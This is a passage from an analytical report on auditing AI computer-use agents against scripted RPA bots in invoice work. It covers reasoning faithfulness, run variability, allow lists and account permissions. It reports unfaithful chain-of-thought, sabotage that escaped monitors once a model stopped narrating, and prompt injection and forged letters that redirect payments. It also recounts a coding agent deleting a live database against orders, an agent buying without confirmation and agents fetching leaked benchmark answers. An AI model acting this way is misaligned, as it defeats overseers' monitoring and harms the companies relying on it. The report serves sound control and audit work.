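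EY, which sells audit and advisory services, interprets COSO's 2026 guidance on generative AI as moving the demand for evidence to the time of the decision. In *COSO 2026 and the governance shift in AI-enabled decision-making*, EY says records of AI-assisted judgements must exist within the reporting period in which the company relies on them, and that "explanations after close do not substitute for evidence". If an accountant asks the agent in January why it paid an invoice in November, the agent generates a new explanation, which may be plausible but is not a record of the decision.

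### Whether the stated reasoning shows why

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A company could meet EY's condition by saving this text, known as a chain of thought, at the time of the decision. It is unclear whether the text gives the model's real reasons, a property that researchers call faithfulness.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* defines it in terms of the path from the prompt $P$ through the reasoning $C$ to the answer $A$. In faithful reasoning, the information that decides the answer passes through the written steps:

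$$P \rightarrow C \rightarrow A$$

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains that in unfaithful reasoning, the model can also go straight from $P$ to $A$, so the text may look convincing without being the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) adds that reasoning must be complete, disclosing every critical cause of the conclusion. The invoice agent could write that it paid because the invoice was approved and due the next day. Both statements would be true, but the text would leave out the letter.

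Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting a hint in a question, then checking whether the model uses the hint and mentions it. Chen and colleagues (not the group behind *AutoRPA*) tried six kinds of hint in 2025. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), the models disclosed their use of a hint in well under 20% of cases. Further training that rewarded correct results raised this rate at first, but it soon levelled off. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading a model's reasoning can flag bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

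Planted hints are artificial, but the problem also appears without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who asked leading models to make the same comparison in both directions. A model might answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with an argument for each. In the paper's own experiments, some actions could not have been predicted from the reasoning, even though the reasoning contained no false reason. Tools that examine a model's internal workings did not help explain the behaviour of Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

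An auditor could borrow one of these methods. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with their own explanations, describes the reasoning $c$ and the answer $a$ to a prompt $p$ as draws from the model's probabilities:

$$c \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid p), \qquad a \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid p, c)$$

The tester then changes whatever the model cited as decisive and runs the model again. Suppose the invoice agent wrote that it paid because the account number matched the supplier's record. The tester changes the record in a copy of the accounting system so that the numbers no longer match. If the agent still pays, the match was not decisive.

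A model's written reasoning is more trustworthy on hard problems than on easy ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the written steps to test whether the errors affect what follows, and relates the steps' influence to the difficulty of the task. If these findings hold for agents in accounts departments, the stated reasons will be least informative for the easy, routine payments that make up most of the work.

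*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an argument by Zaman and Srivastava that the hint experiments are too harsh on the models, because a missing hint may only mean that the model had too little room to write everything down. This makes little difference to an auditor, because the record omits the letter either way. The cause matters more for the remedy, since a longer record might help if the model ran out of room, but not if it left the letter out for another reason.

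The agent's reasoning is still worth keeping. OpenAI monitors it in all internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models. In sabotage tests that Digital Applied cites from Anthropic's June card, no sabotage escaped a monitor that could read the model's reasoning, but 9.2% did when the model stopped narrating. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 could control what it wrote in its reasoning more reliably than nearly all its predecessors, and treats this as weak evidence that monitoring will become harder. If the agent's reasoning mentions a suspicious letter, the company has a lead to follow, but it learns much less if the reasoning mentions nothing suspicious.

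### What a review can still establish

Some parts of an agent's set-up are as easy to check as a script. A reviewer can read the tool list, the permissions and the policies behind run-time controls line by line, and those policies are often ordinary code with fixed branches. The more a company relies on narrow tools and fixed policies, the more of the agent's behaviour it can settle before launch. This kind of review sets limits on what the agent can do but doesn't predict what it will do within them.

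Plain-language instructions may also get a better review than bot code did. An accounts manager who can't read a selector can read "pay no invoice twice" and notice that the instructions don't cover credit notes. With a bot, the manager would probably have approved a description of the process and trusted the developer to build it correctly. But the manager and the model may interpret the same words differently. An agent told to "ask accounts if something looks wrong" may not identify a forged letter as a problem. Microsoft warns that its computer-use tool may not ask for human help whenever a person would want it to, and that such requests don't guarantee that the agent will follow a company's rules.

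It is also unfair to compare agents with an ideal that few bots met. Waddoups's example of a company that did not know how many bots it had suggests that many scripts went unread. But after a wrong payment, someone could still open the script and find the faulty step, whereas an agent's prompt may contain no faulty line.

An experiment could help to settle how much less reviewers can learn from an agent's instructions than from a script. Researchers could give experienced reviewers bot scripts and full agent set-ups for the same invoice process, with faults planted in some of each. The reviewers would predict which account each invoice would be paid into, including invoices with missing bank details or a forged letter, and the researchers would compare these predictions with real runs. If reviewers predicted the agent's payments nearly as well as the bot's, reading the instructions would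 remain a strong control even though the agent's steps varied. If they did well only on ordinary invoices, companies would need to put most of their effort into limits and run-time checks.

Review after the run needs a similar test, in which researchers plant a known cause of the agent's behavior and ask auditors to find it from the log and the stated reasoning. Existing work on faithfulness comes close, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cautions that its measures are task-specific and may not carry over to other tasks. A model that conceals its use of a hint in a quiz question could report its reasons more or less faithfully over thirty steps in an accounting system.

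## Can an agent be held to a known sequence of actions?

Testing each branch of the invoice bot's script shows what the bot will do next month. Observing one run of the invoice agent shows less, because the agent may take different steps the next time it processes the same invoice.

### Why two runs of the same task differ

A language model ordinarily chooses each word partly at random, so an agent built on one chooses its steps partly at random too. Suppose that, when bank details are missing, the invoice agent has a 60% chance of opening the supplier's record and a 40% chance of searching e-mail. Ten such runs will almost certainly include both actions. The model then reads the result of that step before choosing the next one, so runs that differ early tend to become more different as they continue.

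The small numerical effects described earlier remain even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove this chance. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, list rounding and the order in which a server's chips carry out parts of the work among the causes. Computers round as they add, so the order of an addition can affect the last digit. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. On a shared server, the order may depend on what other customers are doing. This difference matters only when two possible words are almost equally likely, but one changed word can send the agent to a different tool.

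Many users can't set the temperature. Suppliers of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, generally don't offer the setting. Průcha and colleagues had no easy way to control it for the Anthropic agent they compared with a UiPath bot.

Working from screenshots adds another source of variation, because the agent sees only what has appeared when each one is captured. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two versions of the software that carries out its clicks. The standard version takes two to three seconds to return a screenshot, and the fast one takes at most 28 milliseconds. In one fast run, the agent opened a "Save As" window and received a screenshot without the window in it. It requested another screenshot 5.8 seconds later and carried on, but in a different run it might have clicked again instead of waiting.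 The agent attempted 50 desktop tasks five times each. With the standard version, 48 tasks received the same score every time, compared with 45 with the fast one.

Even when the screen behaves identically, an agent may reach the right result by different routes. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to clean up a column of film titles in a spreadsheet. It succeeded all five times, using seven, six, five, six and two batches of clicks and keystrokes. In the longest run, which took 97 seconds, it entered formulas row by row and went back to the same paste window. In the shortest, which took 40 seconds, it filled the whole column with one formula.

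### New inputs after the randomness is gone

An open model under the strict control described earlier would take the same steps whenever it received the same invoice, but it might take different steps for a new one.

A tester can sort all the invoices the bot might receive into a few groups, one for each branch of its script. The agent's steps can depend on any word it reads, including a remark in the description field or the subject line of an old e-mail, so nobody can list the groups beforehand. Two invoices that look alike to an accountant may lead the agent to take different steps.

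Rabanser and colleagues measured a mild form of this problem by rewording tasks without changing their meaning. They divided an agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1. The tasks came from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a score of 0.872 for this OpenAI model, so its accuracy was about an eighth lower on the reworded tasks. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a score of 1.000 for its successor, so rewording did not lower that model's accuracy.

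The same treatment caused pronounced drops for several models on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and work with files. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a reworded airline request still leads to one of a few valid sequences of tool calls, while on GAIA a slightly different reading can start a different search, after which the later steps differ more and more. Paying a complete invoice with a narrow payment tool resembles the airline tasks. Tuesday's search for missing bank details is more like GAIA, so it is the part of the job where a company can rely least on past runs.

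### A UiPath bot against an Anthropic agent

Průcha and colleagues compared the two on three exercises from a practice website for RPA developers. The first was to copy employee data from a spreadsheet into a web form whose fields move after each entry. The second was to watch a share price on a web page and tell the user when it fell below $70. The third was to read details from four invoice images and write them to a file. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025.

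| Exercise | Bot: successes | Agent: successes | Bot: average time | Agent: average time | Bot: building time | Agent: building time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving form | 10 of 10 | 0 of 1 | 140 s | – | 40 min | – |
| Share price | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 54 s | 110 s | 38 min | 10 min |
| Invoices | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 20 s | 203 s | 240 min | 15 min |

The researchers tried the agent only once on the moving form because the application kept freezing. The agent had found the right fields each time before the application froze, so the failure came from the software around the model. After its developer spent about 15 minutes correcting selectors, the bot completed the moving form in all ten attempts. The exercise therefore gives little evidence that only agents can cope with changing layouts.

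The other two differences in reliability were not statistically significant. For the invoices, the p-value was 0.087, meaning that two equally reliable systems would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time. But with only ten runs each, the experiment could easily have missed a difference that would matter a great deal in an accounts department. When the bot never fails, the agent has to fail at least five of its ten runs before the test reaches the usual 5% threshold.

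The researchers had also tried to make the agent follow a set path. Simple requests led to frequent freezes, so they switched to step-by-step instructions. For the share price, they told the agent to open the browser, go to the page, open the menu, pick the company and report when the price dropped. The page showed the same prices on every visit, but the agent still failed once. In the invoice exercise, it sometimes opened LibreOffice, an office suite it did not need, and those runs typically failed. Listing steps in the prompt makes the agent more likely to follow them but does not prevent it from doing something else.

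Agents took much less time to build. On the invoice exercise, the bot took four hours to build and the agent took 15 minutes. The bot's time included about an hour reading documentation and another correcting a formatting mistake, but the agent would have been much faster to build even without those two hours. These times only cover work up to the first success. The bot was finished at that point, but the agent went on to fail in four runs out of ten, so someone would have had to improve it or check its work.

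One agent run on the invoices cost about $0.28. If a developer costs $60 an hour, the 225 minutes saved are worth $225, which would pay for about 800 runs. This estimate leaves out UiPath's licence fees, which would favour the agent, and the cost of the agent's errors, which would favour the bot. Průcha and colleagues did not make this calculation, but they similarly conclude that agents suit small automations that rarely run.

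### A script against an agent in a clinic

*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, the healthcare experiment mentioned earlier, used a real process in which a breast specialist logged in to a laboratory's website, found each patient and downloaded mammography and ultrasound reports by hand. The researchers wrote a script with Playwright, a library for controlling web browsers, and built an agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small, cheap model. Both processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart.

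Each exam listed on the website required a decision on whether to download it.

| Both rounds together | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right reports downloaded | 142 | 137 |
| Right reports missed | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong or duplicate documents downloaded | 5 | 11 |
| Wrong or duplicate documents left alone | 309 | 303 |
| Accuracy | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Average time per patient | 16 s | 207 s |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

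The agent took about 13 times as long and cost about six times as much. At 20,000 documents a month, it would cost roughly $3,100 more.

The agent's results also changed more between the two rounds. Its recall, the share of the right reports that it found, was 92.96% in the first round and 100% in the second. The published percentages imply that it made 12 wrong decisions in the first round and four in the second, on the same patients and the same website. The results varied even though the researchers had set a low temperature and ordinary code handled the filtering, downloading and detection of duplicates. They leave the cause to future work. One possible contributor is a second model that took over whenever the main one was unavailable or had hit its usage limit.

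All five of the script's errors occurred because parts of the website load in separate frames, and the script sometimes picked the wrong frame or one that had not finished loading. It made two errors in one round and three in the other, so even a fixed sequence of steps can give different results when a page loads at a different speed. But the researchers could trace the fault to one piece of code and repair it for every patient at once, and the errors did not recur in later tests.

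*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* also reports that both systems reached a "complete download rate" of 100%, defined as the share of registered patients for whom the system collected every expected exam. That is hard to reconcile with the five reports the agent missed in the first round, since at least one patient must have had an incomplete set. The paper uses these step-by-step rates to argue that the two approaches differ in cost and time but not in reliability. Its error counts are better evidence, and they show that the script made fewer errors.

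Neither experiment provides much evidence about the strongest current models, and the layout of the clinic's website did not change during the study. The results do support using a script for stable, repetitive work on one website.

### How consistent newer models are

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of the 165 GAIA questions and the 26 airline tasks that other researchers had found free of errors. They score the consistency of an agent's outcomes by averaging $(2p - 1)^2$ over all tasks, where $p$ is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task.

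A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it or never does. A task completed in half the runs scores 0, and one completed in four runs out of five scores 0.36. An early version of the paper gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result, so the figures in that version understate how consistent agents are.

The researchers also compared the actions the agent took in different runs. One score measures how similar two runs are in how often each type of action occurs, regardless of order. To calculate a second score that accounts for order, they counted the changes needed to turn one run's list of actions into the other's, divided by the length of the longer list, and subtracted the result from 1. Two ten-step runs that differ in two steps would score 0.8.

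| Airline tasks | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency of outcome | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Consistency of action types | 0.857 | 0.883 |
| Consistency of action order | 0.754 | 0.815 |

The newer model completed far more tasks, but its consistency improved only slightly. On average, about a fifth of the actions still differed between two of its runs. Across the study, agents repeated the same kinds of action more reliably than they repeated the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers attributed to larger models having more ways to solve a problem.

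Open-ended work is much less repeatable. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency score of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA, though this score also covers time and cost. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

GPT-6 Astra, a later model, did better. In the test with standard screenshots, it fully completed 42 of the 50 desktop tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. By the Princeton formula, that gives an outcome consistency of about 0.97, although the tasks differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. The tasks were also short, averaging about six batches of actions, and each run started from the same prepared desktop. On a harder set of tasks that took it about 43 batches on average, the model scored 68%, but Aggarwal and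 colleagues did not repeat those runs.

An agent can have the same average pass rate in two runs and still get different results on individual tasks. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on parts of web pages such as menus and forms, ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 tasks. The pass rate was 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks changed result, with about 24 going from pass to fail and about 24 from fail to pass. A company that tracked only the monthly average could therefore miss that payments to some suppliers succeeded one month and failed the next.

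Results also depend heavily on whether a company needs the agent to succeed once or every time. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports that an agent working on simulated websites completed 65.4% of tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 43.3% in all three. The gap was wider in *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimisation problems, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 of 107 problems at least once in three runs and only 14 every time. Retrying helps with a calculation that someone can check, but it works poorly for a payment because the failed attempt may already have sent the money.

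### Twenty steps at 99% each

Multiplying the reliability of an agent's steps, as in the earlier estimate for a 27-step task, assumes that the steps are independent. For 20 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is then

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

Nearly one run in five would fail, even though every step looks safe. The calculation is a useful warning, but real steps are not independent, so the true figure can be higher or lower.

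Agents sometimes notice a mistake and repair it. If the invoice agent caught half its errors before they did any harm, each step would effectively be 99.5% safe and about 90% of runs would succeed ($0.995^{20} \approx 0.90$). Errors also come in groups, because an agent that opens the wrong supplier's record will get the following steps wrong too. At 99% per step, 100 runs of 20 steps contain about 20 wrong steps, which would spoil 20 runs if each fell in a different run but only five if they fell four to a run. Errors linked across runs make things worse, since one forged letter can affect every invoice from a supplier and produce the same wrong payment month after month.

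Difficulty varies between tasks too, so *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives each task its own chance of success and then averages over tasks. In the GPT-6 Astra results, the agent fully completed 87.2% of its attempts. If every task had had the same 87.2% chance of success, the agent would have completed about 25 of the 50 tasks in all five runs ($0.872^5 \approx 0.50$). It completed 42 in all five runs because nearly all its failures were on the same few tasks.

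An agent that always fails on credit notes is easier to manage than one that fails on a random tenth of all invoices, because staff can find the problem and handle credit notes themselves. Companies therefore need to measure how often whole runs succeed for each type of case.

### Steps that serve the goal but break the rules

Even an agent that takes the same steps on every run could take one that nobody wanted, because it is free to choose how to reach its goal.

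Princeton researchers found an example when they audited their own tests. GAIA questions often require browsing the web, and in many cases the agent went straight to a site that hosted a copy of the answers. This made the test worthless as a measure of research ability, so the researchers blocked the sites. Lowering the temperature would not have helped, because going to those sites was an efficient way to answer the questions.

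In the best-known case outside a test, mentioned earlier, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025 although its user had forbidden changes. Another run might have left the database alone, but the agent could delete it only because it had access to the live data and could decide for itself to issue the command. A bot could have deleted it only if its script included a step for deleting data, and a reviewer could have searched for that step.

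Rabanser and colleagues argue that their tests could have given early warning by recording how severe the agent's errors were and checking whether it still obeyed the ban when testers reworded it. This is plausible, but it is a judgement made in hindsight, and a test would have helped only if it included a database the agent could delete. Withholding permission to change live data would have protected the database whatever the agent decided.

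Another reported example is OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that made a purchase without asking its user for confirmation, as it should have. The purchase may well have been the right one, in which case a check of the result alone would not have caught the missing confirmation.

The airline tests measure such faults separately from success. A judging model read the records of each run and looked for broken rules, such as changing a booking without authority, skipping an identity check or refunding the wrong amount. It found no violation in 94.9% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 93.6% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 completed many more tasks than GPT-5.2 but did not follow the rules any better. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models. The judge is a language model, so a difference of one percentage point means little.

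### Which tasks need a fixed path

High consistency does not show that an agent follows the rules. An agent that skipped the approval step in every run would receive a perfect score for action order, because the score compares runs with each other, not with a company's procedure. Companies need to decide which steps matter and then check those.

The order of steps matters when one step is meant to protect a later one. An identity check has to come before an account change, because a later check can't prevent an unauthorized change. Order also matters when a step has effects that a correct final result doesn't undo. If an agent sends a supplier's bank details to the wrong person and then pays the right account, the ledger is correct but the company has still leaked data. Some procedures also have to follow a set sequence because a law, a contract or an auditor requires evidence that each step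 took place.

If someone can easily check the result and the steps have no lasting effects, it hardly matters which steps the agent takes. The five runs on the spreadsheet of film titles were equally good, and making them identical would gain nothing. Rabanser and colleagues likewise advise leaving path consistency out of the overall score for open-ended creative work. Requirements are also lower when a person reviews the output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but they consider it unacceptable without supervision.

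Many business tasks fall in between, with a few steps that must come in a certain order and others that can vary.

| Task | What has to be fixed | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Paying an approved invoice | Approval and account check before payment, one payment per invoice | The order in which the agent reads the fields |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Call to a known number, then a second person's approval, then the change | Almost nothing |
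| Monthly payroll | The whole sequence, including the cut-off date | How someone investigates a query |
| Collecting medical reports | Which patients and documents the agent may open | The route through the website |
| Settling a dispute over a delivery | Approval before any offer of money | Whom the agent asks, and in what order |
| Summarising spending for a manager | Read-only access to the ledger | Everything else |

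A bot or a fixed workflow suits the bank details and payroll tasks, which leave an agent almost nothing to decide, but it doesn't suit the dispute or the summary. Paying an invoice needs only a few rules about the order of steps, and a run-time control can enforce them while the agent gathers information freely.

An auditor can test rules of this kind on every run without knowing the agent's steps in advance. A short program can list every payment in the logs that was made before it was approved. Comparing the agent's steps with one reference run would raise far more alarms, mostly about harmless changes in order, and staff would soon ignore them.

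## Does approving screens in advance still limit what automation can do?

Companies seldom had to police which screens a software bot used, because its developer had already specified them in the selectors. The invoice bot's script lets it act on only three fields and two buttons in the accounting system.

### The selector as an accidental control

Suppose an update to the accounting system adds a window that appears after "Save" and asks whether to replace the supplier's stored bank details. The bot's script has no step for this window, which blocks "New invoice", so the bot stops with an error. In the morning an accountant sees the error, and a developer looks at the new window before the bot handles another invoice.

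Companies saw these stops as a drawback. The hospital that Wornow and colleagues studied stopped automating through screens and built a direct connection. Microsoft, which sells a replacement, describes a bot that needed constant updates because it broke each time a web form changed. But although nobody designed the stops as a control, they also kept bots from acting on screens that no one had examined.

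Approving screens in advance was an imperfect control, because a selector identifies a field by its name and position in the application, not by its meaning. If an update keeps the name "Amount" but changes the field from the total including tax to the total before tax, the selector still matches, and the bot will enter the wrong figure until someone notices.

An agent that encounters the new window reads it and picks a button. In *Supercharge Your Agents with Computer Use in Copilot Studio* (2026), Seethi and Nguyen, two product managers at Microsoft, explain that a bot works through the UI tree, the application's structured list of its windows and controls. With computer use, they write, the model works from a screenshot and chooses an action such as a left click at (200, 300).

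Seethi and Nguyen call this way of handling errors "self-correcting", and it is usually what a customer wants. The agent might click "No" and carry on, or it might click "Yes". Either way, the run finishes without an error to alert anyone that the screen has changed.

Microsoft's tool keeps a record that lets staff replay a run with screenshots and find the step where the screen changed. However, a replay helps only if someone opens it, probably after a wrong payment, whereas a bot's error reaches staff automatically. Companies can also choose to store the logs without screenshots, which makes an entry such as a click at coordinates 200, 300 hard to interpret. A company could restore part of the automatic warning with a short script that checks before each run that the form has exactly the expected fields.

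### From one repaired selector to the whole desktop

UiPath treats autonomy on screen as a range. At one end, AI repairs a single element of an ordinary bot. In the middle, an agent works through one application. At the far end, a computer-use agent acts across several applications as a person would. Approving screens in advance becomes a weaker control at each stage.

The semantic selectors described earlier are a small step from ordinary selectors. A reviewer can still see which application the bot uses, but the company loses some of the warning it would get when a screen changes. If an update replaces the "Save" button with "Save and pay", an ordinary selector that requires the name "Save" finds nothing and the bot stops. A semantic selector looking for the button that saves the invoice might accept the new one.

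UiPath's ScreenPlay is for work within one application. The application is still a boundary, but the reviewer no longer has a list of fields inside it. The invoice bot's approval covered five elements of the accounting system, while an agent's approval for the same system covers every screen its login can open, which may include supplier records, payment runs and user settings.

An agent that works across applications has no destinations listed in its set-up unless someone adds them. UiPath's example is Project Delegate, a desktop agent it described as upcoming. Project Delegate is attended, so a person is at the desk while it works and may notice a strange click. An agent that runs unattended, for example at six in the evening, has nobody there to notice.

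UiPath says that each degree of agency carries a different risk and that controlled agency enforces suitable boundaries for each, but it doesn't describe what those boundaries would be on a screen. Its advice to choose a degree for each task is still useful. If the invoice form changes often but the work does not, a semantic selector removes most of the maintenance while the automation still follows a fixed path.

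Other vendors ask users to approve whole applications. GitHub (2026), which makes tools for software developers, added computer use to its Copilot assistant in October. Copilot asks the user before it controls an application, and the user can choose to always allow that application. In GitHub's demonstration, Copilot works through an expense report in the Safari browser. Approving a browser gives very broad access, because a person can use it to reach most of a company's systems and those of other organizations.

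### What Microsoft's allow list blocks

In Copilot Studio, a builder can give an agent a computer-use tool. Microsoft states that by default the tool can operate on any website or application. To restrict it, the builder has to turn on access control and list the permitted sites and programs.

Entries in the allow list are coarse. A website entry covers every page on the site, and a desktop entry is just the name of a program. The list stops the model from acting on an unlisted site but not from opening it. In Microsoft's example, the list contains only microsoft.com and the Edge browser. The model can still open Bing from Edge's search bar, but any attempt to interact with Bing then fails.

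This gap matters for Tuesday's invoice, which arrived without bank details. The agent could read an account number on a website that imitates the supplier's and type it into the accounting system, while clicking and typing only in places on the list. An unlisted page can also contain hidden instructions, the prompt injection discussed earlier, which can affect the agent as soon as it reads them. Information can leave the company this way too, since a search for a supplier's name and account number sends both to the search engine.

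Microsoft therefore recommends further limits outside the tool. A company can use Intune, Microsoft's device management service, to restrict Edge to trusted websites, and Application Control, a Windows feature, to limit which programs run. Microsoft also advises using a dedicated machine and an account with only the permissions the task needs. Digital Applied, the agency cited earlier, says the leading safety mistake in these deployments is treating the allow list as a firewall.

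Whether a company can follow this advice depends on where the agent runs. According to Microsoft's *Configure where computer use runs*, the quickest option is a hosted browser that needs no set-up. Microsoft manages the browser's environment, the customer's Intune policies don't apply there, and Microsoft does not recommend it for production. Microsoft also offers pools of cloud computers, which those policies do cover. In June 2026 it still labelled both options as previews, so the customer's own Windows machines were the only option without that label.

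Microsoft also tells builders to put full web addresses and exact application names in the agent's instructions. This makes the agent more accurate but doesn't confine it. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a misconfiguration had let models reach real systems during tests, even though it had told them they were in a simulation. A company therefore cannot rely on a boundary that exists only in what it tells a model.

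### What changed after the general release

Microsoft moved computer use from preview to general release on 13 May 2026 and extended it from the United States to all its commercial regions. In *Computer-using agents in Microsoft Copilot Studio are now generally available*, Microsoft's Mustapha Lazrek (2026) presents the release as a more governable way to run agents, with features including allow lists, data loss prevention policies, audit trails and human checkpoints. Three weeks earlier, Seethi and Nguyen's slides still marked the allow list and human supervision as previews.

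The gap in the allow list seems to have remained after the release. On 22 May, nine days later, Digital Applied quoted Microsoft's sentence about opening unlisted sites.

Human supervision changed more. In January, Microsoft said the feature prompted a review of potentially irreversible or unpermitted actions but did not support general requests for confirmation or missing information. By June, the agent could pause and ask a person when a value was missing or several readings were plausible. The company would want it to do this on Tuesday, when it finds no account number.

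The problem is that the model decides when to ask an operator. Lazrek's post promises checkpoints for steps where the agent has low confidence and for decisions that require an operator's approval. Microsoft is more careful in its June FAQ, which attributes the requests to "probabilistic model behavior" and warns customers not to treat them as a fail-safe. An agent that finds the missing value in the forged letter may not ask at all.

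The person who gets the question may not be the right one either. According to Microsoft's early-May guidance on human supervision, only the tool's builder receives the requests and can see the detailed activity. An IT employee who built the invoice agent would have to answer a question that an accountant understands better. Microsoft also warns that the agent may ask for information it should not have, and tells reviewers never to reply with passwords or card numbers. The design is properly cautious in one respect, since the run stops if nobody replies before the deadline.

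Microsoft has since worked on an approval that does not depend on the model's judgement. A roadmap entry from Microsoft (2026), published on 1 September with release due that month, describes a switch that a builder can set for each tool. Every call to that tool then waits for a person to approve or deny it, whatever the agent's instructions say, although the person can also approve the tool for a whole session at once. Microsoft names payments as one use. The switch is a much better safeguard for a tool that does one thing, such as "schedule payment". Computer use is a single tool that does many things, and the entry does not specify whether a person would approve each click or only the start of the session. If approval covers only the start, the accountant would approve the agent's plan to work in the accounting system before the agent had opened the supplier's record.

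### How often it works

In the same June FAQ, Microsoft put the tool's success rate at about 80% on web tasks and about 35% on desktop applications, but it did not describe the tasks or break down the failures. A breakdown would be more useful to an auditor than the rates. The invoice bot usually stops when it fails, and someone enters the invoice by hand, whereas computer use may stop, get stuck in a loop, or save a wrong entry and report success. If the company's accounting system is a desktop program and the 35% rate applied to it, about 65 invoices in 100 would fail, and staff might not know which.

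Microsoft says the tool has difficulty with some controls, including dropdowns and date pickers. Invoice forms often have both, and a wrong due date looks as valid as the right one.

These rates probably understate what the best models can now do. In April, Microsoft offered a choice between OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the newer GPT-6 Astra reliably completed most of the short desktop tasks described earlier. But a company using Copilot Studio in June had the product Microsoft described, not the strongest model on the market.

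Seethi and Nguyen sensibly recommend bots for stable screens, high volumes and critical systems, and computer use for tasks where a stray click does no harm, such as read-only ones. Their scenarios are less cautious. In one, the agent exports a day's transactions from a finance program and posts each to the correct account in QuickBooks, an accounting package, where a misclick would leave a false entry.

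Microsoft sets a similar limit, which is awkward for invoice work. Its documentation lists invoice processing as a use for the tool, and in a sample task the agent copies details from an invoice into a web form and submits the form with "no confirmation needed". The FAQ, however, rules out financial transactions. Entering an invoice is different from paying it, but the invoice agent does both, often in the same application.

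### The right screen and the wrong action

Suppose the company has followed all of Microsoft's advice on websites and programs. The agent runs on its own machine, which can open only the purchasing system, the accounting system and the company's e-mail. The agent searches the e-mail and finds the forged letter saying that the supplier has changed banks. It opens the supplier's record in the accounting system, replaces the account number with the forger's, saves the record and schedules the payment.

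Every screen in that run was on the allow list. The list cannot allow the invoice form while blocking the supplier's record, because both belong to the same application. The bot's selectors kept it out of the supplier's record, because none pointed to a field there.

The change also weakens other controls. A run-time check that compares the payment with the supplier's record will find that the account numbers match. A safer payment tool that looks up the account number instead of accepting one from the agent will retrieve the forged number. A bot that pays the same supplier in another process will also send the money to the forger by following its script.

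A company could try to make agents as precise as selectors made bots. Before each click, ordinary software could look up which element of the application lies at the chosen point and compare it with a list of approved fields. This seems feasible where an application exposes its UI tree, and it would have blocked the change to the bank details. But when an update renames the "Save" button, the check would refuse the click, and the agent would be stuck just as the bot was. A company might well accept these stoppages for a few high-risk fields, such as bank details.

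Graebel, a company that manages employees' moves between countries, checks orders earlier in the process. According to Lazrek's post, Graebel's agent reads service orders that arrive as free-form e-mails, which earlier bots couldn't handle. The agent validates each order against the company's rules before taking any action, then enters it through the screens of Graebel's own system. Uncertain cases go to people. This check should catch a request that breaks a rule, but it can't catch a wrong click made while entering a valid order. Lazrek reports less manual work and more consistent data but gives no figures.

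### Limits on the machine and the account

Security staff could reply that none of this is new. Firewalls, locked-down machines and restricted accounts apply equally to bots, agents and employees. On this view, a company that relied on selectors to limit what a bot could do was neglecting controls it should have had anyway.

The reply is largely right, and the permissions on the agent's account are the best example. If the account can enter invoices but not edit supplier records, the accounting system will reject the change to the bank details, whatever the letter contained and however the agent interpreted it.

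| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio's allow list | Clicks and typing on unlisted sites and programs | Opening and reading unlisted sites |
| Browser or network policy | Opening unlisted sites | Any action on a listed site |
| Application Control | Running other programs | Any action in a permitted program |
| Account permissions | Changes the account has no right to make | Wrong entries it does have the right to make |

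Companies could leave these limits loose for bots in practice because a bot's script never used the extra permissions. The General Services Administration had not properly documented its bots' access. A company that gives an old bot account to a new agent also gives it every permission the bot never used.

New accounts can also start out with too much access. Copilot Studio runs computer use with the builder's credentials by default, and Microsoft warns that anyone who uses a shared agent can then act with the builder's access on that machine. If the head of accounts built the invoice agent, a trainee who uses it could do what the head of accounts can do. According to Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?*, published in November, some agents can now have their own Microsoft 365 account with limited permissions. The agent still needs a separate, limited account in the accounting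 system.

In Copilot Studio, the builder stores each password for a named site or program, and the tool uses it only there, without showing it to the model. A website that imitates the accounting system should therefore not receive the login, even if it fully deceives the agent.

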